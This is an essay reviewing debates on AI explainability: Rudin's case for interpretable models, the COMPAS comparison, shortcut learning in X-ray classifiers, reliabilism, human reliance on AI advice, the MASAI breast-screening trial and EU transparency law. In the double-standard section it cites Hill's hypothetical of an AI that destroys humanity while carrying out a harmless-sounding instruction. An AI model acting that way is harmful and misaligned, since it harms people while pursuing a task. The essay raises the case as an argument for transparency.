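Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand, instead of adding explanations to black boxes afterwards. An added explanation cannot be completely faithful, since one that reproduced everything the model computes could replace the model. Even an explanation that predicts the model's answers well may rely on different information. For example, a model might use age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in American data, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A second model, built to explain the first, could match most of its predictions using race. A judge who relied on that explanation would wrongly conclude that the defendant's race had determined the score.

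Rudin's alternative for this task is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, if the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or if the defendant has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

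where λ is the price of an extra rule. Suppose three rules misclassify 34% of cases and 20 rules misclassify 30%. With λ at 0.01, the short list scores 0.37 and the long one 0.50, so the program picks the short list. With λ at 0.001, the scores are 0.343 and 0.320, and it picks the long one.

On records from Broward County in Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use for bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which staff enter from a survey. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas anyone who read the three rules would see that they ignore it too.

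The comparison with COMPAS, however, is good evidence against commercial secrecy but weak evidence about deep networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's power grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

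The second version of Epic's sepsis model was more accurate than the first, but harder to interpret. Its complexity may not explain the whole gain in accuracy, because the hospitals in that comparison had tuned the second version on their own patients' data.

Rudin proposes two rules for regulators. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Regulators could adopt the weaker rule without first settling whether black boxes are generally more accurate, because each buyer would see how much accuracy, if any, a readable model would lose on the task in question.

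### Images and language

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of at least a million numbers, none of which means anything alone. A rule such as "predict cancer if pixel 40,210 is brighter than 0.6" would be easy to read but useless. An image model has to build its own features from the pixels before it can apply a rule, and people struggle to interpret those features.

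For images, Rudin makes the weaker claim that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. One option for complex data is case-based reasoning, in which a model supports its answer with similar known cases. A doctor could then judge whether the comparison makes sense. But a network may still determine which cases count as similar, and PubMedCLIP matched X-rays of infected patients largely because of their printed annotations. Two such scans would look like a reasonable match, so the doctor might never suspect that the match was based largely on the text.

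Rudin discusses a similar failure, in which Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image. In her view, a readable model, or even an explanation added afterwards, would have exposed this. That is plausible for a printed word, which a heat map can highlight, but less so for a hospital's staining style, which affects the colour of an entire tissue slide.

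For language, the trade-off currently looks real. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, and she wrote before chatbots were widely used. The closest equivalent to a readable language model is OpenAI's weight-sparse networks, which need far more computing power to match the ability of ordinary ones. Sometimes an organisation can avoid the problem by splitting the task. A lender could have a language model copy an applicant's income and debts from bank statements, ask a person to check the figures, and then apply a short, readable rule to them. The language model would remain opaque, but its output would be easy to check, and the lender could explain how the figures led to the decision.

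### Judging a model by its results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not put explainability ahead of accuracy where doctors do not know the underlying causes. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still do not fully know how it works. They rely on trials comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. According to Buijsman, London's main concern is harm to patients. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a tumour, and an opaque model finds 90 of them while a readable one finds 80, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the readable model would mean missing ten more tumours, and a clearer explanation of the result would do little to help those ten patients.

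London's argument applies only if the opaque model is more accurate. If Rudin is right about tabular data, the argument gives a lender or a court no reason to prefer a black box. The two positions conflict mainly over images and language, where an opaque network may be more accurate.

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a related view that they call computational reliabilism. They hold that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if the doctor does not know how it works. They say the theory's approach to opacity is unusual because "it makes no attempts to solve it".

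Their standard requires more than a good test score. Evidence of reliability also includes how engineers specified, coded and maintained the system, and whether experts accept its basis. Buijsman gives the example of software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test but would still fail the standard, because experts do not regard face shape as a reliable sign of criminality.

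That check is easy when the input itself is the bad evidence, but much harder when a model extracts bad evidence from a good input. Any radiologist would accept a chest X-ray as a proper basis for diagnosing COVID-19, so the classifier that relied on printed annotations would have passed. To apply the standard properly, someone has to find out which parts of the image the model uses, either by looking inside the model or by changing the image and seeing how the answer changes. Reliabilism therefore still requires some knowledge of what the model responds to, though not a full explanation of the model.

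Checking a model for fairness may require less knowledge of its workings. Buijsman reports Maya Krishnan's argument that people can detect discrimination from the distribution of a system's outcomes. The study by Obermeyer and colleagues supports this, since they found the health-risk score's bias in favour of white patients by comparing scores with patients' actual health.

### The double-standard argument

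People's reasons are often opaque too, as the experiments on self-reports found. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in steps that can be paraphrased as follows:

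1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If that is true, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from opaque AI.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand more transparency from opaque AI.

Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations from AI systems, but of the kind people give each other. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which explains behaviour through beliefs and goals. A hiring committee can tell an applicant that she lacked experience without describing anyone's neurons. Software could similarly report that a short work history lowered her score, without listing any weights.

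One objection to the first premise is that people who give a reason commit themselves to it. If a recruiter rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, colleagues will call this inconsistent, so the recruiter has an incentive to stick to the stated reason. There is some evidence that giving reasons changes later behaviour. In follow-ups to the card trick with photographs, people who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to choose that face when asked again. Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their own ratings of a policy statement, and many accepted the false rating. The change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it. Explaining a network's output with LIME does not change how the network behaves afterwards.

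The objection is sound but limited. A recruiter who commits to a false reason becomes easier to predict afterwards, but an applicant already turned down still does not know the real reason. Software can also be consistent without making commitments, since an unchanged scoring model will give identical applicants identical scores, which no recruiter can guarantee. People have the advantage mainly over models that change often or choose their answers partly at random.

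Another reply is that intentional explanations are not enough to repair a machine. Cruise's engineers could not have corrected their robotaxi's error without knowing about the wrong position estimate and the mislabelled map. Saying that the car "believed" it had been in a side collision and "wanted" to leave the road describes its behaviour fairly well, but does not identify either fault. An applicant may need only the kind of reason that a committee would give, while software engineers need technical detail. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this, since their argument is mainly about justifying decisions to people.

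Hill accepts the first premise but disputes the second. He argues that human opacity is tolerable because the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe. AI systems differ from one another in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. His extreme example is an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out a harmless-sounding instruction, which no human decision-maker would do. More ordinarily, a network may discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot than the human prejudices people have learned to recognise.

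The evidence on shortcuts supports Hill's premise that models go wrong in unfamiliar ways, but it does not show that more transparency is always the right response. A hospital could also test the model more, monitor it more closely or use it more narrowly. Hill accepts that the relevant difference might disappear if one kind of opaque AI changed as slowly as people do and people had observed it long enough to predict it. A scoring model that stayed the same for ten years would come much closer to this than a chatbot whose developer replaces it every few months.

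### What explanations do for users

Hospitals and lenders often keep a person in charge of the final decision, so the accuracy of the model is only part of what matters. For a yes-or-no question, the accuracy of the final decision is

P(both right) + u × P(only the model right) + v × P(only the person right)

where u is how often the person switches to the model's answer when the model alone is right, and v is how often the person keeps their own answer when they alone are right. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases, only the model in 18%, and only the person in 8%. Someone who always defers to the model will be right 90% of the time. Someone who never listens will stay at 80%. Perfect judgement about when to defer would give 98%, so a good explanation could be very valuable if it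 helped people tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

A better model may not lead to better decisions if people cannot judge when to rely on it. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86% of the time. People were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, partly because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in an experiment where 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

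Making a model readable does not necessarily help people use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw models that made the same predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw a model with few inputs and visible workings were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when it was right to do so. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information to deal with.

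This is strong evidence against the assumption that users who can read a model will catch its errors, but weaker evidence against Rudin's argument. The main benefit she reports from the power grid came from analysts who studied their models and data over many rounds, with far more time than a user who has to respond to a prediction. A readable model can help developers find flaws before release even if it does little for its later users.

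Buijsman concludes that organisations should avoid roles in which people merely check a model's outputs, and that a person should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque model. For example, software might draw a radiologist's attention to a small bright spot on a scan, and the radiologist could then explain the diagnosis from the spot itself. This works when the model points to evidence that people can evaluate themselves, but not when it returns only a risk score. Even with such evidence, the radiologist's explanation may leave out part of what influenced the decision.

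### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best way to find out whether people and a model do better together is to test the combination. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the screening method even if nobody knows how the software works.

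In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cases) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse than the standard method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The top of the interval is an 18% increase, so AI narrowly met that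 standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the 12% fall in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance.

The evidence that AI found more cancers is firmer. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase reported in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

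However, screening found 76 extra cancers, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found in the next round, at a later and more dangerous stage. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. The main outcome does not distinguish between these cases, and it does not directly measure deaths from breast cancer.

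Even with these limits, MASAI is much better evidence than a test of the software alone, because it measured what happened when radiologists worked with the AI, including the effects of any tendency to trust it too much. For this use, it strongly supports London's view that a hospital can have good grounds to adopt a tool without understanding how it works.

### When the model or the patients change

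The MASAI trial tested a particular AI system used by Swedish radiologists to screen Swedish women, with a rule for when to use a second reader. Its results do not show that a hospital could safely let the AI replace both readers.

A new version of the software raises a similar problem. A lithium tablet made next year will contain the same compound as one made today, but a retrained network can behave differently even if its average score stays the same. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. A developer could release several versions in that time, and repeating a trial of 100,000 women for each would be impractical. A smaller check is to run the old and new versions on stored mammograms from the trial. If both versions give nearly all women the same score and mark the same areas, the trial results probably still apply. If they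 often disagree, the stored images can help show which version is more accurate, but not how radiologists will respond to the new markings.

A trial's result can also reverse when the mix of patients changes. For example, AI might lower interval cancers from 1.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 in most women but raise them from 3 to 6 per 1,000 in a small group whose scans look unusual. If that group made up 5% of a trial, the overall rate would fall from 1.77 to 1.63, and the AI would look beneficial. In a clinic where the group made up 30% of patients, the rate would rise from 2.09 to 2.78. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, so a different mix of either is less likely to reverse the result.

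Partial understanding is particularly useful when conditions change. If engineers know that a model responds to the grain in images from one make of scanner, a hospital with another make knows to retest the model. Otherwise, the hospital has to guess which of the many differences between its patients and the trial's might matter. A trial can justify using an opaque model in conditions close to those tested, and knowing what the model responds to helps people judge how far the trial's result extends.

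### What the affected person is owed

A trial cannot settle what a lender owes to someone it turns down. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque system can wrong people even if it is reliable and fair. A job applicant who learns that she was rejected for weak references can look for better ones, but if she learns nothing, she cannot plan around the decision and so has less control over her own life. A secretive hiring committee does the same harm, so the objection does not depend on holding models to a stricter standard than people.

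Vaassen's argument requires only limited transparency. An applicant needs to know which changes would alter the result, and a lender can often find this out by running an opaque model on altered data. Similarly, a person can know that turning a knob makes a radio louder without knowing anything about its circuits. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan when twice the applicant's income minus her debts is at least $50,000. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $15,000 falls $5,000 short. She would qualify with $5,000 less debt or $2,500 more income. The lender could learn both facts by testing the model, even if it could not read the formula.

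Statements of this kind are called counterfactual explanations. Rudin doubts that they are good enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person. Paying off $5,000 may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. A true counterfactual can also reveal a bad rule, for instance if the applicant would have qualified with a different postcode, but she could then at least challenge the rule.

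### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet. That firm later gave the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions like this one. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a form that the person can understand.

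Handing over an algorithm or listing every step of the calculation is not enough, because few people could understand either. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

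In 2018, Rudin complained that European law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful. The words "actually applied" partly resolve this, since a plausible account of a different procedure would not be enough. But the judgment does not require anyone to understand the network's internal workings. If counterfactuals are sufficient, a company can comply by testing an opaque model, as in the loan example.

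The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among them. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Given the experiments on reliance, giving someone the power to override a model may be much easier than ensuring that they use that power well.

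The EU postponed both articles in July 2026. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates:

| Duty | Applies to | From |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | Decisions based on most of the listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 |

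If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The European Commission may also limit some duties for certain regulated products if other EU laws give equal protection.

Under Article 86, people can ask the organisation that made a decision to explain the AI's role in it and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendment did not postpone this article, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment left unchanged apply from 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and the rules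 for that classification do not apply until December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then. Until then, a rejected borrower's clearest claim is probably under data protection law, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

The amendment also affects companies that build on someone else's AI system. If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. A hospital supplier could then learn about flaws in the system it builds on. However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and it can disclose only the flaws it knows about.
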